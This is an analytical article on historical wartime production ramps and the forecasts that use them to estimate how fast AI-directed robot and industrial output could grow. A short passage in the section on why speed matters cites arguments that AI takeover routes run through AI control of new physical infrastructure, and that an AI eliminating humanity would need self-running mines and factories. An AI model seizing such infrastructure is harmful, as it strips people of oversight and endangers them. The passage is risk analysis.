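# Historical production ramps and the possible speed of AI-directed industrial growth

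## What does it mean to say that past production ramps limit AI-directed growth?

During the Second World War, American output of fighter aircraft grew about 2.8-fold a year, while the world economy takes around twenty years to double. Forecasters often start from such wartime surges when they ask how fast factories, power plants and robots could multiply once artificial intelligence plans and manages the work. They disagree about whether wartime rates are roughly the most that industry can do, a starting number to multiply, or the least to expect.

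A production ramp is a period in which output of a product or an industry rises much faster than its earlier trend. The usual measure of its speed is the annual production multiplier, one year's output divided by the previous year's. A plant that makes 1,000 aircraft one year and 2,800 the next has a multiplier of 2.8. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, puts the multiplier for American fighter aircraft at 1.25 before the wartime surge and 2.8 during it.

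Doubling time is another measure of the same speed. It is the time output takes to double at a steady growth rate, and in months it equals 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual multiplier). For the wartime fighters, with an annual multiplier of 2.8, that gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.030, or about 8 months. The earlier multiplier of 1.25 gives a doubling time of about three years. Over three years, a multiplier of 2.8 would raise output 22-fold.

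Rapidly increasing output of one product is much easier than growing a whole economy at the same rate. American fighter output could rise so fast partly because car factories switched from cars to weapons, so some of the gain came at the expense of other production. A claim that *all* physical output could double every twelve months therefore goes far beyond the fighter record, even though fighter output doubled in only eight.

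### Ceiling, anchor and floor

The claim that past production ramps limit AI-directed growth treats a past rate as a ceiling, the fastest growth to expect. A forecaster can also use a past rate as an anchor, a starting figure to adjust, or as a floor, the slowest growth to expect. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

A production record cannot establish a ceiling by itself. Fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, but that doesn't prove that 3.5-fold growth was impossible. An argument for a ceiling has to identify what held the old ramp back and show that the same obstacle would hold back a ramp under AI management. One possible obstacle is construction lag, the delay between committing resources to a plant and getting output from it. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is no object,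 and two years or more in most Western countries. Another is a shortage of parts. Humanoid robots need precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the 2025 supply would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. But that was already some thirty times the number of humanoids built in 2025, and Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold expansion of reducer supply plausible if demand surged. If suppliers could relieve the shortage within a few years, it would slow a ramp but not cap it.

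Using past production ramps to anchor a forecast requires comparable cases and a reason for the size of any adjustment. History helps with the comparison but provides little evidence about the adjustment, since no superhuman planner has ever run a factory. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* guesses that superintelligent help could make a ramp 2 to 10 times faster than past ones, while the scenario *AI 2027* has factories converting about five times faster than they did in the Second World War, a figure also presented as a guess. The choice of cases is also open to dispute. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its base rate, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) warns of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a different analogy. The essay proposes specifying how many AI workers there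 are, how fast they think and what machinery they control, and then working out the engineering.

A past growth rate can serve as a floor only if the evidence shows that the conditions behind it will be present again. Todd noted that many large companies have sustained growth of around 30% a year, doubling about every 32 months, and called that a likely lower bound. This floor is fairly modest, because those companies grew in peacetime with ordinary customers. Wartime rates are less reliable as floors, because governments then had the authority to redirect entire industries, while a company with an excellent AI system and a large order book has no such power over its suppliers. Denain and Rivière point out that demand for robots able to replace much of manual labor could be far larger than any wartime order, and they leave open whether the past cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robotics.

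The same number can be used in both roles. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) as a rough research note. The note looked at how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply and took "days or weeks" as an upper bound on how fast a population of robots could eventually double. A commenter on the LessWrong copy had expected "lower bound", and asked why evolution should have found the fastest method. The disagreement was over whether engineers could beat the animals' breeding rates, not over the rates themselves.

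### From AI managers to robots that build robots

In AI-directed production, AI plans, engineers and manages, while people, robots or both do the physical work. This covers several quite different situations, and past growth rates may be a good guide to only some of them.

AI-directed growth would most resemble the historical ramps if AI did the planning and people did the physical work. Forethought describes workers who wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch the job and advise them as they go. The same data helps the system reorganize whole factories and coordinate large projects. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI similarly instructs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Forethought estimates that this kind of direction could raise physical output about tenfold: roughly 2× from bringing workers closer to the best, 3× from running firms as well as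 the top ones, and 2× from office workers moving into manual jobs. The 3× is probably too high, since top firms may owe part of their advantage to better equipment or a better product, which advice alone cannot supply. The gain would also happen only once, because people can only work so efficiently. At the wartime growth rate of fighter production, output would rise tenfold in about 27 months, and better direction could not raise it further.

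Robots then take over the physical work, gradually and unevenly. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produced about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Human workers in conventional factories have to build the early robot workforce, so its growth is itself a production ramp. Denain and Rivière study this early period. They assume ordinary engineers and managers throughout and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots.

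Once robots build robots, along with the factories and machines needed to make them, growth can feed itself, which Forethought calls an industrial explosion. The more plausible form is a large collection of specialized machines that make parts for one another and can together reproduce the whole collection, so no humanoid robot would have to build a copy of itself. With unchanging technology and enough raw materials, such a system would grow at a constant rate. If robots became twice as easy to make, that rate would double. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doublings would take on the order of a year each, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. The note also describes a later stage of nanotechnology, in which machines build at the atomic scale, and wartime aircraft plants offer no guidance for that stage.

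These stages need not arrive together. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people and would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. If he is right, there could be a long period in which AI directs a human workforce. The historical rates would be most relevant in that period, because plants would still have to hire workers and wait for machine tools, as they did in 1942. None of the past ramps took place in an economy that could manufacture its own workforce.

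### Why the speed matters

Fast growth turns a small head start into a large lead. If an economy doubles every twenty years, starting two years early yields about 7% more output. If it doubles every year, the same two years yield four times the output, as Binder (2026) observes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Industrial capacity has long been the basis of military power. The researcher Carl Shulman went further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, saying that war with a rival one or two years behind "might be no contest". The strength of that conclusion depends heavily on the growth rate, and in one of his illustrations machinery doubles twelve times in a year, a 4,096-fold increase.

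Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive advantage without fighting, by growing larger than everyone else combined. The country that gains this advantage might not be the one that builds the best AI. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one.

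Speed also determines how long people have to notice problems and respond. Shulman compared fixed election cycles during such a boom to a British prime minister who won office in 1800 and still holds it today, with the whole Industrial Revolution falling inside one term. Forethought observes that many routes to an AI takeover pass through AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster building makes a takeover possible sooner. Cotra similarly argues that an AI system that eliminated humanity could not keep operating for long unless it had mines, power plants, chip factories and robots that could run without people.

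AI development also depends on physical industry. It needs chips from factories and electricity for data centers, so an industrial boom would increase the supply of both and could speed up further progress in AI. A slow ramp would leave even very capable AI systems short of computing power and of the laboratories and test equipment that many new technologies require.

### The two opposing arguments

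Those who think past rates are close to the limit argue that the great ramps already had most of what AI is supposed to provide. Wartime governments had urgent demand, huge budgets and the power to redirect industry, yet the United States still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. They also argue that better planning does not remove the need for physical inputs. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that nobcan ramp up one advanced product without also ramping up every component that goes into it, and that robot factories would need robot mines, which would need equipment of their own. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots. He bases this on his coverage of delivery robots and self-driving cars, where factories, maintenance and regulatory approval all took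 longer than enthusiasts predicted. He adds that much of the knowledge of how to run a chip plant exists only in the heads of its staff. In Clancy and Besiroglu's 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that growth stayed near 2% a year for more than a century while electricity and computers transformed American life. He explains this by bottlenecks, because when machines speed up some tasks, the tasks that still need people limit the overall speed.

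Those who think past rates understate what is coming reply that every one of those ramps was short of workers, which AI and robots could supply. Binder argues that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces because building many more factories would be pointless with nobody to staff them. If factories could also produce workers, the economy could reinvest far more of its output. Using American production data for 402 industries, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year with no new technology, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the debate, answers the point about electricity and computers by arguing that neither could substitute for human labor in all kinds of work, so neither removed the limit that slow population growth places on the workforce. Erdil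 and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, list a rapidly expanding AI labor force among three main reasons to think growth could accelerate about tenfold, and weigh them against nine counterarguments that include regulation and production bottlenecks. Binder argues that regulation would slow the build-out in some places without stopping it everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors.

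## How fast were past ramps, and how should their speed be measured?

Fighter aircraft were not the fastest of the wartime ramps. Denain and Rivière compared growth before and after a sudden jump in demand in six cases, four from the Second World War and two from the war in Ukraine. The multipliers in the table are theirs, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| Case | Annual multiplier, before → after | Doubling time, before → after |
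|---|---|---|
| US fighters | 1.25 → 2.8 | 37 → 8 months |
| US tanks | 2.57 → 4.47 | 9 → 5.6 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 → 1.91 | 30 → 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 → 4.65 | no growth → 5.4 months |
| US and EU artillery shells (Ukraine) | about 1.0 → 1.7 | no growth → 16 months |
| World FPV drones (Ukraine) | 1.11 → 1.32 | 80 → 30 months |

The "before" growth rates differ widely. American tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year, and the shock made it grow faster, while rubber and shell output went from flat to growing rapidly.

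The drone figures are harder to interpret. FPV (first-person-view) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers using a video feed. Denain and Rivière describe production that began in artisan workshops and passed 2 million a year. But growth of 1.32-fold a year multiplies output by only 2.3 in three years, too little to turn a few workshops into an industry of that size. The worldwide count presumably includes production that was already large before the war.

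### One product against a whole economy

The American economy as a whole grew far more slowly, even at the height of the war. Real GDP (total output adjusted for inflation) rose 92% between 1939 and 1944, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*. That is 14% a year, fast enough to double output in 5.3 years. Growth peaked at 19% in 1942.

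American industrial output excluding construction grew slightly faster, according to the OECD's *Production, Sales, Work Started and Orders*. It rose 2.2-fold over the same five years, or about 17% a year, with peak growth of 26% in 1941. It then fell by 14% in 1945 and by another 14% in 1946. The starting point makes the growth look more impressive than it was, because industrial output in 1939 was almost the same as in 1929 and a decade of depression had left idle plants to reopen.

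Rapid peacetime industrialization was slower but lasted longer. Japan in the 1960s, South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s and China in the 2000s each grew by roughly 10% a year, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. At that rate an economy doubles in a little over seven years and grows 2.6-fold in ten, which is more than the US economy grew between 1939 and 1944.

Most of the gap between the growth of fighter production and the growth of GDP comes from reallocation. *Wartime Prosperity?* (Higgs 1992) divides the American labor force, including soldiers, into defense work, other work and unemployment. Between fiscal years 1940 and 1944, defense work rose from 1.8% to 40.3% of the labor force, while other work fell from 82.4% to 58.4% and unemployment fell from 15.7% to 1.3%. So about five-eighths of the increase in defense work's share came from other work and three-eighths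 from unemployment.

Aircraft makers drew on this shift more heavily than most. Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, a report for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that the industry grew from at most 100,000 workers in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943. No country can multiply its whole workforce by 21 in four years. When employment in engine plants peaked, car companies managed half of the workers there.

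Materials and suppliers moved in the same way. Aircraft companies had trouble finding subcontractors until the government cut back civilian car production, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the Army Air Forces. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, the War Department's assistant secretary for air, protested that the Navy was still using aluminum for soda fountains and lockers, and warned that the aircraft program would need more than 80% of aluminum production.

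A VoxEU commentary on the American war economy collects estimates of how much total income rose for each dollar of military spending. Gordon and Krenn put the gain at $1.80 while the economy still had unemployed workers and unused capacity, and at 88 cents once manufacturing reached capacity in the second half of 1941. Barro's estimate for wartime spending is about 60 cents, which implies that each dollar displaced 40 cents of private activity. Car and housing production stopped, and by Higgs's figures, real private investment fell 64% between 1941 and 1943.

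Total output still grew, partly because more people worked and worked longer hours. Civilian employment rose from 47.6% of the population aged 14 and over in 1940 to 57.9% in 1944, and the average factory week rose from 38 hours to 45. A country can't repeat either gain many times. The relevant wartime figure for a claim about all of industry is therefore growth of about 17% a year, not the multipliers for tanks or fighters.

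### Growth from a small base

Very high growth multipliers are easiest to reach when initial output is close to zero. Synthetic rubber is an extreme case of this base effect. Growing 4.65-fold a year for four years would raise output about 470 times, which is only possible for an industry that barely existed at the start.

The monthly fighter counts show how the effect fades. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of statistical tables from the Army Air Forces, the military accepted 28 fighters from factories in January 1940 and 264 that December. Monthly output rose more than ninefold in those eleven months, but by only 236 aircraft. The 2.4-fold rise between December 1942 and December 1943 was by far the larger industrial achievement, because it added 1,674 aircraft a month.

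Measured over full calendar years, fighter output in the same tables grew by a factor of 2.6 in 1941, 2.4 in 1942, 2.2 in 1943 and 1.6 in 1944. The average is about 2.2, which means output doubled every ten to eleven months. All four factors are below the 2.8 that Denain and Rivière use, so they presumably started from an earlier year or counted differently. If the measurement starts in 1942, when output was already over a quarter of its 1944 level, the average falls to 1.9 and the doubling time rises to 13 months.

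Measured growth can depend heavily on whether the figure for the starting year covers all twelve months. *The Production Record* gives 1,162 fighters for 1940 because its table begins in July, while *Aircraft and Equipment* gives 1,689. Treating those six months as a full year would make fighter output appear to have grown 3.8-fold in 1941, when it actually grew 2.6-fold.

A forecaster can limit the base effect by reporting the number of units added alongside the multiplier and by ignoring growth before output reaches a meaningful size. The threshold is a judgment call, but factories still make so few humanoid robots that a fast doubling time is weak evidence about later growth.

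### Counting aircraft, pounds or dollars

The measured speed of the American wartime aircraft ramp depends on whether output is measured in number of aircraft or in pounds, as the totals in *The Production Record* show. A light trainer and a four-engine bomber count equally in the number of aircraft, but factories shifted toward bombers as the war went on. The average aircraft, excluding spare parts, weighed under 3,500 pounds at the beginning of 1941 and almost 11,000 at the end of 1944.

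| Measure of US military aircraft output | Increase, 1940–1944 | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | 16-fold | 2.0 | 12 months |
| Engine horsepower | 27-fold | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Dollar value | 30-fold | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Airframe weight, including spares | 45-fold | 2.6 | 9 months |

The difference was largest toward the end. In 1944 the number of aircraft produced grew by only 12%, which makes the ramp look finished, but their total weight grew by 45%.

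In Germany, by contrast, counting aircraft overstates the growth in production. German factories shifted toward small fighters for defense against Allied bombing, and the average airframe weight fell from about 7,000 pounds in 1941 to just over 4,000 in 1944. The number of aircraft Germany produced rose by just under 60% in 1944, but their total weight rose by only 23%. American output grew about twice as fast as German output by weight that year, although German output grew faster by count.

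The ramp looks slower when measured by labor than by the number or weight of aircraft. In Levenson's monthly figures, the number of aircraft rose 8.8-fold from January 1941 to May 1944 and their weight rose 30-fold, but the number of airframe workers, including those at subcontractors, rose only 6.6-fold. The working week lengthened by about two hours, so total labor hours rose close to sevenfold. Hours measure labor input, so they understate output growth when workers become more productive.

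Output can also be measured by value added, the value of what a plant produces minus what it pays for parts and materials. This measure is useful when suppliers do much of the work. By January 1942, some aircraft companies subcontracted as much as half of their work. A company that bought more wings and tails from suppliers could deliver more aircraft even if its own workers contributed no more than before. Counting finished aircraft would attribute the whole increase to the final assembly plant.

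Manufacturers can also game production counts. Aircraft manufacturers wanted a good record on completed aircraft, and *The Production Record* describes how they sometimes kept to schedule by neglecting spare parts. By the summer of 1941, spare parts were so scarce that the Air Corps used about a fifth of its newly delivered aircraft for parts. Many other aircraft left the factory officially complete but then went to modification centers for guns, armor or radios. These centers employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. The published counts therefore overstate how quickly usable aircraft became available, especially early on.

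Weight is probably the best simple measure of what American aircraft plants could produce, since it includes spares and accounts for bigger aircraft. But it counts a pound of trainer the same as a pound of bomber. A unit count would be close to meaningless for robots, because they range from small vacuum cleaners to humanoids.

### Prices in a command economy

Measuring total output means adding tanks to shoes, which requires a price for each, and wartime prices are a poor measure of value. The government controlled civilian prices, banned some products outright and bought munitions on its own terms. Higgs argues that the usual picture of a wartime boom is therefore indefensible. He compares several series for real gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, including some by Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from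 the index values.

| Series | 1944 output (1939 = 100) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 estimate | 193 | 14% |
| Commerce Department, 1975 estimate | 173 | 12% |
| Kuznets, revised | 136 | 6% |
| Kuznets, peacetime concept | 122 | 4% |
| Higgs, without military spending | 105 | 1% |

The series differ mainly in how they treat war goods. Kuznets's revised series leaves out soldiers' pay and subsistence and corrects for overpriced munitions. His peacetime concept counts only what reaches consumers or adds to the capital stock, including durable military equipment. Higgs removes all military spending because he considers defense at best a cost of keeping a society safe enough to produce things people want. The choice even changes whether measured output rose or fell after the war. In 1946, official GDP fell by 12%, while Kuznets's revised series rose by 8%.

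Kuznets did not go as far as Higgs. He argued that in a struggle for national survival, winning the war is an economic purpose at least as important as individual welfare, so war goods belong in the total. Other economists argue that the standard series can measure production even if they are a bad measure of well-being. Higgs rejects this too, because any total has to weight its components by value, and a command economy suppresses the market prices needed to do so.

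On living standards, the historian Harold Vatter pointed out to Higgs that the civilian population fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944, so consumption per civilian rose faster than the per-person figures suggest. Higgs accepted the arithmetic but replied that the official data overstate total consumption. VoxEU's commentary largely supports Higgs, since consumption per person, measured with corrected prices, stayed below its 1940 level throughout the war.

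Higgs's lowest series is the wrong measure for forecasting industrial capacity. He reports that American factories built 86,338 tanks between mid-1940 and mid-1945, and much of the same labor and steel could have been used to build tractors instead. His evidence on what civilians gave up is a good reason to distrust wartime GDP as a measure of prosperity, but a weaker reason to think that factories were producing little more than in 1939.

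Measuring production alone still requires choosing which year's prices to use. A B-17 bomber cost about $301,000 in 1939–41 and $204,000 in 1944, so the bombers built in 1944 add 47% more to measured output at the earlier price than at the later one. Goods whose output surges often become cheaper, so using prices from before a ramp tends to exaggerate total growth. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis now uses a chained index, which updates the price weights each year, and 1944 output on that index is still 192% of the 1939 level. Old price weights therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement.

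Hidden inflation cannot explain most of the gap either. Price controls kept official prices down while quality fell and black markets spread. Estimates of how much the official index understated the 1944 price level range from 4.9% (Mills and Rockoff) to 13.4% (Kuznets). Applying Kuznets's figure to the highest series would lower its growth from 14% to roughly 11% a year, which is still very fast. Most of the remaining gap comes from whether war goods are counted and how they are valued.

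### Ramps that stalled

Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which a shock forced a rapid increase in production. Such a search favors successful ramps, because a ramp that fails early leaves little output to count. But the wartime records do contain some disappointing ramps.

The best known is Willow Run, the Michigan plant where Ford planned from the start to build B-24 heavy bombers on an assembly line. Ford had enormous resources and long experience of mass production, but it struggled to adapt car-making methods to airframes and needed more help from aircraft companies than it had expected. Willow Run delivered 24 bombers in 1942, while Consolidated Vultee's San Diego plant delivered 1,123 of the same model. Ford then made 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944, and the plant became the leading example of aircraft mass production. Its multiplier of 54 for 1943 is another example of the base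 effect.

Brewster, a smaller manufacturer, never had a comparable recovery. The plant-by-plant tables in *Aircraft and Equipment* show that output at its Pennsylvania plant fell from 311 aircraft in 1941 to 188 in 1942, while national production rose about 2.5-fold. Part of the drop came from switching from fighters to dive bombers. Output reached 704 in 1943 and slipped to 634 in 1944, and production ended before 1945. The Army Air Forces also backed aircraft made of steel and wood, hoping to save aluminum, but the results were disappointing.

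One way to reduce this selection problem is to follow the same product in every country with usable records, whether or not its ramp was fast. *The Production Record* gives yearly aircraft counts for four countries. Between 1941 and 1944 the average annual multiplier was 1.8 in Japan, 1.7 in the United States, 1.5 in Germany and 1.1 in Britain. British output barely rose between 1943 and 1944, from 26,263 aircraft to 26,461, although the country was fully committed to the war. Measured by weight, the British multiplier is higher, about 1.3, because Britain was also switching to heavy bombers. Even so, wartime urgency alone did not guarantee growth close to the fighter or tank rates in Denain and Rivière's table.

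The choice of years creates a similar bias. British aircraft output grew 1.9-fold in 1940, early in its expansion. A forecaster who used only that year would find a British ramp as fast as the Soviet tank ramp, but would find no ramp using only 1944. Averages over a fixed period are much safer to compare.

### From six cases to a growth rate

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks sped up growth by roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. They divide the multiplier after the shock by the multiplier before it. Soviet tanks are at the bottom of the range at 1.45 (1.91 / 1.32), and American fighters are at the top at 2.24 (2.8 / 1.25). Shells (1.7) and American tanks (1.74) fall between them. The other two of the six cases, synthetic rubber (4.65) and drones (1.19), lie outside the range.

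Denain and Rivière then apply the range of 1.4 to 2.2 to today's robots. Production of quadrupeds, four-legged robots used mostly for inspection and security, doubles every 10 months, an annual multiplier of 2^(12/10), or 2.30. Multiplying this by 1.4 gives 3.22, a doubling time of 7.1 months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.05, a doubling time of 5.1 months. Denain and Rivière report 5 to 8 months, which matches this arithmetic at the fast end and is slightly more conservative at the slow end. Eight months would correspond to a speed-up of only 1.23, close to the drone case. The rubber ratio would give a doubling time of 3.5 months.

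The phrase "1.4 to 2.2 times faster" compares annual growth multipliers, not percentage growth rates. Fighter output went from growing 25% a year to growing 180% a year, a sevenfold increase in the percentage rate, but the annual multiplier rose only from 1.25 to 2.8, a factor of 2.24. In effect, Denain and Rivière assume that a shock adds a fixed number of doublings per year, between about 0.5 and 1.1, whatever the earlier growth rate.

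Multiplying the number of doublings per year, instead of adding to it, would forecast much faster growth. Fighters went from about 0.3 doublings a year to 1.5, a 4.6-fold increase, and the same multiplier would make the output of quadruped robots double every 2.2 months. This method also can't be applied to rubber and shells, which had no growth to multiply. Adding doublings makes more sense for a product that is already growing quickly, but six cases are too few to show that the number added stays constant.

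The top of the range also depends entirely on the fighters. Replacing the 2.8 with the average multiplier of 2.2 from *Aircraft and Equipment*, while keeping the pre-war figure of 1.25, lowers the fighter ratio from 2.24 to 1.75. The range is then roughly 1.4 to 1.75, and the projected doubling time for quadrupeds is six to seven months.

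## How have forecasters used past ramps?

Forecasts of AI-directed robot production rely heavily on one example, the wartime conversion of American car factories to weapons production. Carl Shulman made the comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, and several later forecasts use the same reasoning with different numbers.

Shulman compared the robot industry, which made hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year and earned tens of billions of dollars, with the car industry, which made over 60 million cars and earned more than $2 trillion. He suggested converting car production to robots, and noted that American industry had completed an earlier conversion within several years without superhuman management. If the converted plants made robots with the same total weight as the cars, they would produce about a billion human-sized robots a year. An industry ten times larger would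 produce 10 billion. After that, human manual labor would hardly matter, and the robots could double their own numbers in under a year and later in months.

The wartime ramp therefore explains only the first wave of robots in Shulman's account. He derived the later doubling times from payback, the time a machine takes to produce enough to pay for its replacement. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he again argued from payback times, and also from how fast living things reproduce. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complicated organisms breed more slowly, so a complicated industrial economy might need years to double. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to scarce food and the years people spend learning. He noted that farm chickens with unlimited feed grow larger than wild adults within six weeks, and that a new computer can run a copy of an already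 trained AI. The chicken example is weak, though, because the feed comes from fields, mills and trucks that somebody else built, and a self-expanding economy would have to build its own.

### Converting car factories by weight

Todd turned Shulman's suggestion into an explicit calculation in January 2025. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each. Todd assumed that half of that weight would carry over into robots weighing 80 kg:

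90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

He rounded this to a billion and thought converted factories might reach it in under five years. The calculation assumes that every car factory in the world is converted, leaving none to make cars. Converting half of them would still give about 420 million robots, which is the same order of magnitude.

Measuring capacity by weight is a more serious problem. Much of a car's weight is in large, simple parts, while a humanoid has 20 to 40 precision reducers in its joints, along with motors and sensors. Other measures of the car industry's capacity give very different answers. Denain and Rivière estimate that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and that RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by Agility Robotics, could make about 0.09 robots per square foot. At those rates, a converted plant would make roughly one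 robot for each car it used to make. Capacity could also be measured by revenue, using Shulman's figure of $2 trillion for the industry and Todd's prices for robots.

| What the converted car industry keeps constant | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Weight of output, with half lost in conversion | 840 million |
| Output per square foot | 80 million |
| Revenue, at today's price of about $100,000 a robot | 20 million |
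| Revenue, at an eventual price of $2,000 a robot | 1 billion |

The figure of a billion is plausible for an industry that has already learned to make robots for $2,000, roughly the cost Todd thinks they could eventually reach, but much less plausible for car plants in their first years after conversion. Even the floor-space figure may be too high, because Denain and Rivière based it on RoboFab's target of 10,000 robots a year, reduced by 40%, and the factory currently makes between 150 and 500.

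One reader told Todd that factories are rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers that can fill a region, and one missing part can stop the line. The reader compared humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which workers still build largely by hand, and expected humanoids to take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production. That comparison now looks too pessimistic. Manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and Denain and Rivière point out that reducers need tolerances of micrometers rather than nanometers and don't require clean rooms.

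But the point about suppliers is sound. Building a billion humanoids a year, each with six planetary reducers (the type used in joints that carry heavy loads), would take 6 billion reducers a year, and the world makes about 3 million. To expand 2,000-fold in five years, production would have to grow about 4.6-fold a year. The American synthetic rubber industry grew that fast during World War II, but only for four years and from almost nothing.

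Lithium looks like a smaller obstacle. Someone suggested to Todd that batteries for a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's current lithium output. Denain and Rivière put battery production at 2 billion kWh a year, so a tenfold increase would provide about 20 kWh per robot. Tesla's Optimus humanoid uses about 0.3 kW by Todd's figures, so a 2 kWh battery would run it for nearly seven hours. At that size, a billion robots would need as much battery capacity as the world makes today. Supplying them on top of existing uses would mean doubling production, which is still hard, rather than increasing it tenfold.

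Todd also considered the case where manufacturers could not use car factories. Tesla's car production more than doubled in many individual years, and at a doubling each year, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years. His guess that superintelligent help would speed this up 2- to 10-fold shortens that to between about 20 months and eight years. The forecast therefore depends on two uncertain assumptions, whether car plants can be converted and how much AI speeds up growth, and the wartime record is evidence only about the first.

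### Wartime speed as the slowest case

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Todd with what he called "wild guesses". If people ran the effort with wartime determination, he expected output to grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. If superintelligent AI ran it and governments waived red tape, he expected the same total increase in about one year. He argued that about five times wartime speed should be the lower bound when superintelligence is involved at every level. For the upper bound, he looked to nanotechnology and the laws of physics.

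This lower bound already assumes a fivefold improvement that nobody has observed, so it can be no more secure than that assumption.

The human baseline of tenfold growth a year for five years is also too fast. Todd replied that American wartime production did not quite achieve it, and the measured ramps fell well short. Growing 100,000-fold takes 11 years at the fighter rate of 2.8-fold a year, and seven and a half at the rubber rate of 4.65-fold. Dividing those times by five gives about 27 and 18 months, compared with the 12 months that Kokotajlo guessed. Growth would still be very fast, but correcting the history roughly doubles the forecast time without changing any assumptions about AI.

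*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a similar story in more detail, with two endings that both imagine a faster version of a wartime conversion. In the ending where the AI race continues, the special economic zones of the United States and China produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. In the ending where the leading company slows down to fix its AI's goals, conversion begins in February 2028. The United States makes about a million cars a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that converting 10% of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Projections in the story then reach a million a month by the middle of the year.

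That assumes one robot for each car, which is far more conservative than Todd's nine and close to the ratio based on floor space. The timing is the weak step, because going from 100,000 to a million a month in four or five months means doubling output every five or six weeks or converting many more plants at the same time. According to a footnote, this is faster than any past conversion of assembly lines, but could be possible if superintelligent AI directed every worker and tracked every supplier's deliveries.

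The total includes autonomous vehicles and assembly equipment as well as humanoids, so it is less extraordinary than it sounds. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. Making a million humanoids a month would be more extraordinary, because 12 million a year is about 750 times the number built in 2025.

Another co-author, Scott Alexander, explained the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. His example is Willow Run, which reached a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford for a factory. He attributes that speed to nearly unlimited money, government support, talented managers and Ford's existing capacity, and he expects that a superintelligent AI could get all of these. The argument is that superintelligence can do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three. Alexander is skeptical of this step,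 though he says he has only "vague heuristics" to set against his colleagues' research.

Going from three years to one is a threefold speed-up, but the scenario's appendix uses fivefold. Willow Run is also a favorable example to start from. Even in 1944, its best full year, it averaged one bomber every 2.2 hours around the clock.

The similarity of these forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters had worked independently. Alexander refers readers to Todd's essay for the robot numbers. Todd had agreed with Kokotajlo that another fivefold speed-up sounded plausible, and Kokotajlo then co-wrote the scenario that uses that figure. The figure comes from a small group of people who read and discuss each other's work.

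### Precedents against a count of parts

Unlike the other forecasters, Denain and Rivière estimated the same ramp in two ways. They assume ordinary human managers, so their result is a baseline for what a large demand shock might do by itself and can't show how much AI direction would add.

Their first estimate uses precedents. They suppose that demand for humanoids jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year. By then, they assume, the doubling time has lengthened from today's six months to about nine. Three more years at that pace would multiply output by 16 and give 3.2 million a year with no shock at all. Denain and Rivière then raise each year's growth multiplier by the 1.4 to 2.2 times that they found in past ramps:

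- Low: 200,000 × 16 × 1.4³ ≈ 8.8 million a year
- High: 200,000 × 16 × 2.2³ ≈ 34 million a year

They report this as roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The high end again depends on the fighter figures, and it falls to 17 million with the ratio of 1.75 from the Army Air Forces' full-year counts. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed slowdown before the shock. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach 12.8 million by the end of 2030 without any shock.

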